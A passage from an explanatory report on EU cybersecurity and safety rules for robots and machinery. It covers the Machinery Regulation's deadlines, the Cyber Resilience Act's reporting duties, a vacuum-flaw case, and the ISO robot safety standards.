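In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups urged the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027 so that companies would not have to adapt their products twice. IBF Solutions also pointed out that prEN 50742, a planned technical standard on protection against corruption, was running late. There is no sign that the Commission agreed. In autumn 2026, the Swedish research institute RISE still gave the January date when advertising a webinar on the regulation's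 stricter cybersecurity requirements, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document on that year's amendment gives the same date.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), that amendment will move the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as a vision system that detects people, from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to write them. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements apply, but its detailed rules for AI are unfinished.

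The Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products. According to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and to some of the remote data processing they depend on, so it could cover a robot's cloud service. The Act's main duties include controlling access, shipping products with secure default settings and fixing flaws without delay. These duties would address most of the missing logins found in robots so far.

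The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties are already in force. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

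These deadlines probably would not have made SharkNinja act faster, because the 24-hour deadline would not have applied without evidence that attackers were using the vacuum flaw. The duty to fix flaws without delay is more relevant to the 141 days that owners waited, but it does not apply until December 2027.

International standards give more detail for particular kinds of robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the guidance on working near people from ISO/TS 15066 and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. The standards are generally voluntary, but a machine that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.
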